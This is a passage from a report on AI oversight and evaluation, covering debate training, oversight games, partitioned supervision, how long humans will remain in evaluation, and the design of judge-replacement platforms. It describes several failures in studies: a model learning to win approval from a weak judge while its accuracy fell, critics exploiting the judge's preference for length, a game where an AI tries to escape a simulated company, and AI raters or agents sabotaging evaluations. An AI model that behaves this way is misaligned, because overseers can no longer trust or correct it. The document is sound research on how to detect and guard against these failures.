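All these experiments used models without further training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate still works when models are trained to win. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. The judge didn't have the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

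Without debate, the model learned to produce solutions that the judge would approve, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, the same model also played a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge to reject the solution. The judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
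|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the correct answers. The gain is only two points, but accuracy also didn't collapse later in training. The second finding is more useful, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

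It worked only when critiques were limited in length. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a real flaw in a complicated argument may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. No person takes part in these verdicts, so this version replaces human rating during training and leaves people to check the results.

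### How oversight weakens as the capability gap grows

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how much stronger a system can be before a weaker model can no longer oversee it. They had models play four games, in which the overseer judged a debate, looked for hidden faults in code, tried to identify a secret enemy in the party game Mafia, or tried to stop an AI in a simulated company from escaping. The researchers then fitted lines relating success in each game to a model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena score.

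Under the standard formula, a gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. At that gap, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the simulated escape. Debate's lead means little, because a judge flipping a coin would be right half the time.

These estimates already assume the best use of a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps works 90% of the time, all four work only 66% of the time.

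The figures are rough. In the code game, even the strongest attackers beat the weakest overseers only about half the time, so the 10.0% presumably comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the models that Engels and colleagues tested. The models were also following instructions to deceive, and describing an escape in a story is different from carrying one out. The games support the claim that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, but a company can't use them to determine how large a gap is safe.

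Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge. This doesn't contradict the point above, because they measured a different gap, the one between critic and judge. A critic's extra ability helps the judge if the critic uses it to find real faults, while extra ability in the system under evaluation hurts if the system uses it to hide faults. A company that uses one model in both roles gets both effects and has to test which is larger.

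### Partitioned human supervision

Sometimes no single person can answer a question, but specialists can each rule something out. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments. Their method, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, works on multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to one specialist's field:

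1. For each question, pick one of the options at random and ask its specialist whether it is the answer.
2. If the specialist says yes, record it as the correct answer.
3. If the specialist says no, record it as ruled out, and note whether the AI system had picked it.

When the system is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, where K is the number of options. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of those, so it exposes one error in every K − 1 on average. The system's error rate is therefore K − 1 times the rate at which it picks the ruled-out option:

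accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × rate at which the system picks the ruled-out option

If a system picks the ruled-out option on 10% of four-option questions, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. Yin and colleagues write the formula as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option. Here q is 90%, so the formula gives 3 × 0.90 − 2, which is also 70%.

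The method works only if the option is chosen at random. If specialists instead ruled out whichever option looked most absurd, the system would almost never have picked it, and the formula would give the system an accuracy close to 100%.

A label that rules out one option gives less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more labels. If a model is 70% accurate on questions with four options, it takes about 386 of these labels to match the precision of 100 correct answers. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes about 7,100. On a small test with 16 industries as options, the estimate based only on these labels had a standard deviation of about 16 points, too large to be useful. Combining them with any available correct answers gives a more precise estimate than using either alone.

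On larger tests, the estimates came close to the true figures. For GPT-5-nano on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, estimates from 300 rulings averaged 77.0%, compared with 78.0% from the full set of answers. But Yin and colleagues generated the rulings from known answers rather than asking specialists, so the experiments confirm the arithmetic but don't show whether specialists can rule options out reliably. The formula would multiply any mistakes they made. If specialists wrongly ruled out the correct answer in 2% of rulings on four-option questions, a system that got everything right would appear to be 94% accurate.

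Partitioned supervision is also limited to what people collectively know. If every specialist can reliably say whether the answer lies in their field, asking all of them will reveal it. The method makes asking them all unnecessary when an evaluator needs only an average score. It suits questions that no single person can answer, such as which team's component caused a software fault, but not a proof that nobody understands. It can't show whether a particular answer is right unless the specialist's ruling happens to settle it.

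### Testing a method before anyone needs it

Researchers test oversight methods on questions that are too hard for the people using them but not for experts, because nobody can measure how well a method works on questions that have no trustworthy answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual design, called sandwiching. A non-expert supervises a model that is capable of the task but may not do what the person wants. Experts later mark the result, and researchers measure how far it falls short of what expert supervision would have achieved.

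The result needs to be compared with the model's own accuracy as well as the non-experts' unaided work. Suppose non-experts get 60 of 100 questions right alone and 75 with a new method, while the model gets 80 right. The method adds 15 correct answers, but that is still five fewer than people would have got by accepting all the model's answers. Counting how many of the model's 20 errors they caught is also useful, since the purpose of oversight is to catch those errors.

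Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simple methods in two studies with people who knew that the model was usually but not always right. They found no overall advantage, although in one study, showing arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. They also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and found that its participants probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. That knowledge gap shrinks as models improve, so a method that worked in tests with an old model may fail with a new one.

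Sandwiching also can't prove that a method will work once experts can no longer mark the answers. Researchers can repeat the test on harder and harder questions. If the benefit shrinks each time, they have little reason to expect any on questions that experts can't mark. They should train the models against the method before testing it. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned during training to win through length, so a test of the untrained model might have missed the problem.

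## How long will people remain in the evaluation loop?

A prediction about how long people will stay in the evaluation loop means little unless it specifies which human tasks it covers, because a company can stop using nearly all its raters and still say truthfully that people are in the loop. Suppose people rate all 10,000 answers that a company's chatbot gives each month. If an automated judge takes over and people rate only an audit sample of 200, human rating falls by 98%. But people still measure the judge's errors and approve the release, and a person wrote the rubric.

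| Human role | What could end it |
|---|---|
| Rating each output | A cheaper judge that is at least as accurate as the raters |
| Rating an audit sample | Another source of reference labels, or work that people can't judge |
| Resolving disputes | People doing no better than the judge on disputed items |
| Writing the criteria | A model that reliably predicts what people want |
| Answering for the decision | A change in law or custom |

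Human ratings of each output are already becoming unnecessary for short factual answers, where an automated judge with a reference answer agrees with people nearly all the time. The need for someone to take responsibility for the decision to use a system has little to do with the judge's accuracy. If a hospital uses a chatbot, its patients will want a person to be responsible for that choice even if the judge that approved the chatbot is excellent.

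### Three reasons to expect a long human role

Jain and colleagues, who ran DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, give three reasons to keep people involved as AI improves. People may still have skills that AI lacks, AI needs people to tell it what they value, and a capable AI rater might not be trustworthy.

In 2026, Jain left DeepMind and founded a nonprofit, Sampura Research, with Joshua Jacob, who had also worked at Google. It has nearly $11 million in grants and pledges from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The founders expect people's strengths to complement AI's for many years, though they accept that AI may turn out to be the best evaluator of AI. Their prediction is too vague to test as stated, but their first project could provide a test. They plan to build better judges and compare human, automated and hybrid ones on a leaderboard. If the hybrids' lead over automated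 judges shrinks with each generation of models, people's skills are becoming less useful for evaluation.

The evidence on skills is weak so far. Routing uncertain items to people has produced small gains or none, including in the study by Xu, Jain and colleagues.

Jain and colleagues also argue that a person and a judge together may be harder to fool than either alone. Suppose a judge passes 5% of bad answers and a rater passes 20%. If both must approve an answer and their mistakes are independent, 1% of bad answers get through. If the rater misses everything the judge misses, 5% get through, the same as with the judge alone. The real figure is probably in between, since people's errors partly overlap with a model's. However, this protection requires a person to read every answer the judge passes, which is the role companies have most reason to cut. A system can also learn to exploit raters'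 weaknesses, as chatbots trained on human approval have done.

Even experts may not keep their advantage for long. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems to test AI models. He comes up with some that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gets the answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour.

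### Authority over values

The argument about values is harder to refute by improving models. If nobody would endorse what an AI system does, even after careful thought, the system isn't acting in line with human values. Jain and colleagues add that values change, and that a model is unlikely to predict what people want in a completely new situation without their input.

But having authority over a standard doesn't make someone good at applying it. A patient can decide whether she would rather live longer or have fewer side effects, and no model can overrule her, but that authority doesn't help her notice that the AI has miscalculated the dose. The argument from values therefore supports a human role in writing the criteria and settling disputes about what they should have included, but it doesn't show that people should rate every output against them.

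Even writing the criteria might not take much human time. If a model could accurately predict what a committee would decide, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Arena's AutoEval similarly predicts how visitors to Arena's site will vote. It seems right that real people would still have to check whether the predictions are accurate, and keep checking because values change. But they would only need to answer enough questions to check the model, and the model would answer the rest.

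People's answers can also depend on how someone frames the question. Sophie Bridgers, who led the DeepMind study with Jain, has suggested a way to write an AI system's rules that could reduce this problem:

1. Carefully chosen people discuss a series of questions.
2. A model drafts rules from their answers and shows what the rules would mean in particular cases.
3. The people object where the draft misses something they care about.
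4. The model revises the rules, and can point out objections that contradict one another.

The model does most of the writing, but people decide whether the result is acceptable.

### Distrust of AI raters

Jain and colleagues' third reason is that an AI rater might sabotage the evaluation. People can too, but institutions have much more experience guarding against dishonest people.

Distrust of an AI rater is a good reason to have a check it can't influence, but that check doesn't have to be a person rating outputs. Ordinary raters did badly when Xu and colleagues asked them to spot sabotage by AI agents, although the reference labels in that test were doubtful. Tests with known answers may offer better protection, because the AI rater can't change the answers. Distrust is a stronger reason for people to keep the power to stop a system, and to refuse to approve work they can't verify, than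 it is for them to keep rating outputs.

A supposedly human rating may also come from a model. Tangermann, in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*, reports on Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data and grade AI outputs. A spokeswoman said some contractors had been caught using AI to rate the outputs. If they used the model the company was worried about, their ratings would not protect against it.

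### The expectation that the role will shrink

Many researchers who study oversight expect people to matter less as AI matches or overtakes them on most tasks. This is partly why their experiments often use models in place of human judges, though models are also cheaper and faster.

Jain and colleagues don't entirely disagree. They describe a default path where AI alone consistently beats people and AI together, which would leave little reason to keep people in most decisions. They think researchers have to work for complementarity, and they expect this to get harder because researchers will struggle to collect reference labels good enough to show whether people help. People could therefore lose their place in the audit sample even if nobody had shown that the judge was reliable.

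Research on professional work also somewhat supports this expectation. Fortune (2025) reports on an advertising study that seems to challenge the idea that people working with AI always do better than AI alone. But doing a job well is different from judging whether someone else has done it well, and the same caution applies to King and Worthington's finding that editors preferred AI peer reviews.

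People's role in rating each output is the most likely to shrink. Their role in resolving disputes may shrink next, unless organisations get better at finding the items that people evaluate better than the automated judge does.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, has a different objection to Sampura's plan. She thinks the industry relies too heavily on general benchmarks, and she wants evaluations designed for the particular ways people use AI. She points out that regulators don't declare a drug safe in general, because its safety depends on the illness, the dose and the patient.

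The evidence supports her, since the accuracy of automated judges and the value of routing both vary by task. A single score for a hybrid judge could hide these differences. Sampura could partly meet the objection by reporting results separately for each use. Someone would still have to decide which uses to test and what counts as a failure in each, which is part of writing the criteria.

### What forecasts of AI progress leave out

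Forecasts of general AI progress often include dates, but not for the end of human evaluation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. This is a company's goal for its own product, so it is weak evidence of what will happen. If OpenAI meets the target, there will be much more research to evaluate, but the target doesn't determine who will evaluate it. OpenAI says it has already built an automated "research intern", and that people still set its research priorities.

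The forecasting group AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would grow from one day to eight days in 12 to 13.5 months, and people rating an audit sample would have much longer pieces of work to check. But the time horizon measures how well models do tasks, not how well they judge them, and a 50% success rate that is impressive on eight-day tasks would be no better than chance for pass-or-fail verdicts.

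The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its expert panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, expect it in 2047. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

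Such a system would also be better than most professional evaluators. But an automated judge could overtake people at marking legal answers long before AI overtook professionals at everything else, so 2050 isn't a forecast of when raters will become redundant. It also doesn't limit how long people can be useful, because a rater who is less accurate than an automated judge can still improve the combined result if the two make different mistakes. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

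Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, expects millions of people to spend the next decade teaching machines judgment, nuance and taste, according to Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026). He has an obvious interest in this forecast, since Mercor sells their work. He also expects people to teach an agent to do something once so that it can do it a million times. That would mean work for people who write criteria and examples, but little for people who rate one output after another. Arno Solin, a professor of machine learning at Aalto University, is less hopeful. Dagens PS quotes him as saying that he wouldn't recommend a future career in data labelling to anyone.

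### Hiring and pay

AI developers are spending more on human experts, though much of the money pays for training data rather than evaluation. Минфин reported in February 2026 that Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that by August the figure was more than $4 million a day for 30,000 contractors. At the average pay Mercor gives, $111 an hour, $4 million buys about 36,000 hours. This is little more than an hour a day per contractor, so most of them probably work part-time or irregularly.

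Some human evaluation work consists of writing criteria. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria because no program can test a financial analysis or an advertisement the way it can test whether code runs. Katya's project stopped after two days. On her next one, she rated chatbots' conversations with users, so developers were still paying people to rate outputs.

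Experts earn much more than other raters. Dagens PS reports that Mercor offers doctors $110 to $250 an hour, while the average AI trainer across the industry earns $31 and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Mercor's CEO, Brendan Foody, says AI companies want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. Developers evidently think expertise is worth paying for, but high pay also reflects what doctors could earn elsewhere, so it doesn't show that their ratings are better than an automated judge's.

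The record of Elon Musk's company xAI is mixed evidence that experts are replacing generalists. In September 2025, it laid off at least 500 of the 1,500 people who labelled data for its chatbot, Grok, but kept hiring specialists (Entrepreneur, *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*). The following March it was recruiting bankers and credit analysts (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance*, 2026). By June it had paused hiring of specialists too (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot*, 2026), though it still had hundreds of experts that month (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team*, 2026). A pause at one company could have many causes, but it shows that expert work isn't secure.

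Adding people to the loop doesn't always make checking more careful. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes how a project for a leading AI laboratory tripled its workforce while the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. The company withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

Total spending is also a poor measure of how much human effort goes into each output. If a developer triples its spending on people while its systems produce ten times as many outputs, spending on people per output falls by 70%. The figures are therefore consistent with both Foody's prediction that people will have more work and the expectation that they will rate a shrinking share of AI output.

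### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems however accurate they are. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking students' work. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Whether the duty covers an automated judge depends on what it judges. A judge that scores a chatbot's answers for the developer's own use normally wouldn't count as high-risk. A panel of automated judges like GPBam, which grades German law exams, probably would if a university used it to give students marks.

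Even then, the Act doesn't generally require a person to check every mark. Its strictest rule is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk uses, the law keeps a person responsible for the decision and able to intervene, but doesn't specify how many outputs people must rate.

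The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Jain and colleagues describe complementarity as a requirement for effective oversight under Article 14. This goes further than the text, which requires that people be able to understand and override the system, but not that the person and system together be more accurate than the system alone. Their practical point is still good, because someone who can't recognise a bad output has little use for the power to reverse it. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output,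 but in DeepMind's experiment, warnings didn't prevent over-reliance.

Audits required by law may involve even less human rating. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city's rules define the auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgment, but the audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. Code can calculate this without anyone rereading the applications. Someone must still be responsible for the audit, but nobody has to judge whether the tool assessed each applicant correctly.

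### The argument that people ought to stay

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should build systems that work well with people, whether or not people would otherwise remain useful. Most benchmarks compare an AI system working alone with a person working alone, and researchers tend to consider a problem solved when the system wins. Kulveit and colleagues think this steers research towards replacing people, which could increase inequality, devalue human skills and eventually leave humanity without power. They want evaluators to measure how much better people do with AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* makes a similar case.

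The proposed first test would give participants real problems from open-source software projects. Some participants would work alone and others with AI, either in real time or by passing work back and forth. The AI would also work alone. Researchers would count the problems solved and check whether participants accepted good suggestions and overrode bad ones. They would also test participants without AI before and after the session, so that a tool would score poorly if it helped people fix more bugs but left them worse at fixing bugs themselves. An ordinary benchmark would rate such a tool well.

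The measurement part of the argument is convincing. Kulveit and colleagues cite research showing that the AI system that is most accurate on its own isn't always the best partner, because people may find it hard to predict when it will be wrong. A benchmark that leaves people out could therefore favour the wrong product. The economic part is more speculative. Companies may replace people because it is cheaper, whatever the benchmarks reward, and the paper gives no example of a new benchmark that changed this.

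For cases where AI makes the decisions and a person supervises, Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how many errors the supervisor catches and how long she can keep paying attention. An organisation with a legal duty of oversight could use the same measures to find out whether its overseers catch errors.

The proposal changes what evaluators test, not who grades it, so it doesn't require human raters. An automated judge could score every team's work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that models could also stand in for the human users in early tests. They would still want real people in the final tests, because a simulated user probably doesn't get tired or show a real user's biases.

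## How can a platform be built to take in better evaluators later?

An organisation that expects automated judges to improve should make its current judge easy to replace. Its evaluation platform, the software that runs evaluations and keeps the results, has to let a new judge score the AI system's earlier output. It also has to show whether a change in scores came from the AI system or the judge.

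### The parts of a platform

In this invented example, a retailer uses a chatbot to answer customers. A customer wants a refund for a kettle she bought 40 days ago. The shop's limit is 30 days, but the chatbot tells her the refund is on its way. The table shows her conversation's path through the platform.

| Part | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Holds the requests to evaluate | The customer's request and the refund policy in force that day |
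| System under test | Answers the request | Every message, and every action such as a call to the payments system |
| Stored transcript | Keeps all of this unchanged, with the chatbot's version | The same record to every evaluator |
| Evaluator | Judges the transcript on one criterion | A verdict |
| Routing rule | Picks out verdicts that need a second opinion | The transcript, to a person or another judge |
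| Aggregation | Combines the verdicts on each conversation, then all conversations | A pass rate |
| Report | Presents the result | The pass rate, its margin of error and the version of every part |

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a platform at Meta for AI agents that serve customers on behalf of many businesses. The evaluator reads stored transcripts, so a judge built later can score old conversations. Stored transcripts are less useful for testing a new agent. The customer was replying to the old agent, so a "yes" may answer a question that the new one never asks. For these tests, a language model plays the customer. It has to raise everything the original customer wanted and add no other requests.

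The Meta platform also keeps each business's prices, policies and procedures in one versioned store. Without it, two judges could disagree about a delivery date only because one of them had an old price list.

Luo and Gao also separate aggregation from judging. One judge decides whether the agent invented a fact, another whether it followed the business's procedure, and another whether the business had supplied the information the customer needed. Logical rules then combine the answers and assign each failure to the agent, the business or both. If the company changes its definition of success, it edits the rules without changing the judges.

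### One form of verdict for people, judges and code

Every evaluator should receive the same transcript and return the same kind of record. Here are three verdicts on the kettle conversation:

| Field | Programmatic check | Automated judge | Human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Any promised refund exists | Answer follows the refund policy | Answer follows the refund policy |
| Score | Fail | Pass | Fail |
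| Confidence | Not applicable | 0.85 | High |
| Evidence | No refund in the payments log | The chatbot's message to the customer | The 30-day limit in the policy |
| Evaluator version | Code, version 3 | Model, prompt and settings | Rater 12, instructions version 4 |

With a shared format, the retailer can send an item to a person instead of an automated judge without rewriting the aggregation or the report. It can also compare any two evaluators that have scored the same criterion. A new kind of evaluator, such as a judge that can log in to the payments system, only has to produce a record in that format.

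The evidence field lets a reviewer see that the judge never looked at the policy. The version field has to record the prompt and settings as well as the model's name, because changing any of them can change the scores. Confidence is the hardest field to compare across judges, since 0.85 from one may mean something quite different from 0.85 from another.

The platform should also record what each evaluator had already seen, because raters who see a judge's verdict tend to repeat it. On the Meta platform, the first human reviewer does not see the judge's verdict. If the reviewer and the judge disagree, a more skilled reviewer decides after seeing both verdicts and the judge's reasoning.

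Some evidence suggests that a judge should score one criterion per request. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of having a judge rate how openly a model voiced the suspicion that it was in a test. One judge scored about forty qualities at once, and the other scored only this quality, using the same wording for it. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, the correlation with human ratings was 0.763 when it scored everything at once and 0.815 when it scored this quality alone. The judge that scored everything at once also rated this quality about one point too low on a ten-point scale.

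The comparison covers 65 transcripts, one criterion and one human rater, who could see the judges' justifications. Ahlqvist and colleagues give no margin of error for the gap. The choice of model mattered far more, since GPT-5.4 reached only 0.247 even when it scored one criterion at a time. Separate requests cost more, but they let a team replace the judge for one criterion without changing the others. They suit an overall score less well. Ahlqvist and colleagues kept the all-at-once judge for their general rating of worrying behaviour because that rating summarises the others.

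### Inspect as a working example

Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), already works largely this way. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, each evaluator, called a scorer, is a function that takes the model's output and a target, such as the correct answer, and returns a score. The score has a value and four optional fields: the answer found in the output, an explanation, a short reason code, and metadata for anything else. A scorer that checks whether a number is within 1% of the right one returns the same kind of object as a scorer that consults a language model.

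Inspect's score has no separate field for confidence or evaluator version, so a team that wants them beside each verdict has to put them in the metadata. Adding human ratings also takes some work, but a scorer is a function, so a team could write one that looks up a rater's verdict in a spreadsheet. Reviewers can also correct scores by hand, and Inspect keeps an audit trail of the edits.

In Inspect, a team chooses its automated judge by assigning a model to the "grader" role when it runs the evaluation, as UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains, so changing the judge takes one setting. If nobody assigns a grader, the model under test grades itself by default. Since judges tend to favour text like their own, a team should nearly always mark the role as required, which produces an error if no grader is assigned.

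Inspect also supports a panel of judges. It records each vote and assigns a grade only if more than half of the whole panel gave it. If two of five judges return nothing readable and the other three split two to one, the item gets no score.

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* separates the model's failures from the judge's. If the model ignores the required format, its answer counts as wrong. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the item out of the average and counts it as unscored. This avoids penalizing the model for the judge's failures, but it can inflate the pass rate if a new judge's unreadable verdicts are mostly on bad answers. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are good, and the new judge gives no readable verdict on ten of the bad ones. Even if it judges the rest correctly, the pass rate rises from 80% to 89%. A team comparing two judges therefore needs to compare their unscored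 items as well.

Inspect can save a model's outputs without scoring them, and a team can score the saved log later. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* shows how to do this with a different scorer, or with several grader models in turn. Inspect adds new scores beside the old ones by default. A team can choose to overwrite the old scores, but this is usually a mistake because the team can then no longer compare the scorers' results.

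The old scores may also be impossible to recreate, even with the same judge. Language models vary between runs, and Inspect's standard grading prompts contain a new random code each time. The code marks where the answer under evaluation begins and ends, so an answer can't include a fake ending followed by instructions to the judge. Rescoring old logs is also a security risk because the rescoring command runs code that the log names. UK AISI's *inspect score* advises using the command only on trusted logs.

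### Why a new judge breaks comparisons over time

Suppose the retailer's pass rate falls by nine points the week it changes judges. The chatbot may have got worse, or the new judge may be harsher. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much judges can differ in harshness, using hypotheses fixed before data collection. Twelve judges from four providers each marked 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays that two trained raters had already scored.

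On the Brazilian essays, the twelve judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above it (Llama 3.3 70B). Each judge's correlation with the human scores was still between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation ignores a constant difference. A team that chose its judge by correlation would not have seen the 219-point spread. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the spread among the judges' averages was 15% to 33% of it.

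Harshness also changed between versions of what looks like the same judge:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams, its average score would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote just as well. The next update could raise scores, as the change from Sonnet 4 to 4.5 did.

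Updates clearly changed a judge's agreement with people in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had predicted instead that updates would change a judge's harshness but leave agreement about the same, which would make the change easy to miss. A team that tracked agreement would probably have noticed a change, but not which way the scores had moved or how far.

These five comparisons are between models with different names, so they aren't evidence that providers alter a model without renaming it. To check for such changes, Sunkavalli had the judges mark the same 12 essays at three points in the study. This revealed instead that Sonnet 4 had stopped accepting requests because the provider had restricted access to it as an old model. A platform can therefore lose its judge before anyone has compared it with a replacement.

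### What anchoring costs and what it fixes

The standard remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have scored. The team measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on these items, then adjusts the judge's other scores by that amount. In Sunkavalli's test, the judges' typical error on other essays was 191 points with no adjustment. It fell to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first 10.

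Adjusting the average doesn't fix disagreements about individual essays. Measured against human scores with a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite originally wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After anchoring on 100 essays, it still wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so a school couldn't use it alone to decide who passes. On some of the English essays, the judges were also harsher towards strong writers than weak ones, which a single adjustment can't correct.

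Most of the work is human marking. The audit's 110,571 requests cost about $460, but the essays already had human scores. If a teacher took ten minutes per essay, marking 100 would take about 17 hours. The school could reuse the marked essays for the next judge, as long as its students, exam and marking standards hadn't changed much.

Checking for a change between two versions takes less work because it requires no human scores. Both versions mark the same essays, and the team compares the results. With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes in the table. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus required about 100 essays.

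Sunkavalli added these tests of remedies after registering the study, so they are more tentative than the main results. The Brazilian human scores come from practice websites that give no information about the raters, so it is uncertain how harsh the judges were. The differences between judges don't depend on those scores, but they may depend on the prompt. Rewording the English marking instructions considerably changed the order of the judges from lenient to harsh, so a team should treat a new prompt as a new judge.

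### Revising a judge that is already in use

The Meta study followed judges through repeated revisions. Luo and Gao measured each judge by the share of real cases it detected minus the share of non-cases it wrongly flagged. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

One set of judges looked for failures that were the agent's own fault. It had been in use for over a year when the company first audited it on live conversations, and it scored −0.022, no better than guessing. Tests of the individual judges had looked acceptable, and human reviewers had been making up for the set's poor overall performance. In later audits it scored 0.22, 0.33 and finally 0.550.

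It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from revising the judges. The company also changed its guidelines, rater training and audit samples in the same period, and the human reviewers improved as well. The gains then levelled off for ten weeks.

Luo and Gao also compared judges, people and a combination of the two at deciding whether an agent had completed the customer's task.

| | Judge only | Human only | Combined |
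|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The combination was the most accurate for both agents, but the results have no confidence intervals. All the published rates for agent A fit a sample of 78 conversations, or a multiple of that. If the sample was 78, the combination got five more conversations right than the judge did, which chance could easily explain. The rates also imply that agent A completed the task a third of the time. An evaluator that always answered "not completed" would have been right 67% of the time, about as often as the human reviewers.

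Only the combined process had a more skilled reviewer settle disagreements, so some of the gain may come from that extra review rather than from combining people with a judge. A fairer comparison would give the human-only process a second reviewer too.

### Replacing a judge, step by step

Suppose the retailer wants to replace judge A with a newer judge, B. (All the retailer's figures are invented.) It first draws 200 stored conversations at random as an anchor set. Three raters who can't see either judge's verdicts decide by majority vote whether the chatbot handled each conversation correctly. They find that it handled 150 correctly and 50 incorrectly. Both judges then score the same 200 conversations.

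| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good conversations passed | 141 of 150 | 138 of 150 |
| Bad conversations passed | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Pass rate | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Agreement with the majority | 85.5% | 91.5% |

Judge B looks better, but the retailer needs a rule for deciding whether it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one for deciding whether a judge can stand in for a human rater. It needs at least three raters and typically 50 to 100 items:

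1. Leave out one rater. On each item, check whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters.
2. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's figure, because the judge is cheaper. The judge beats the rater if its own figure is still significantly higher than the result.
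4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The retailer's 200 conversations give these counts:

| Rater left out | B closer than the rater | Rater closer than B | A closer than the rater | Rater closer than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
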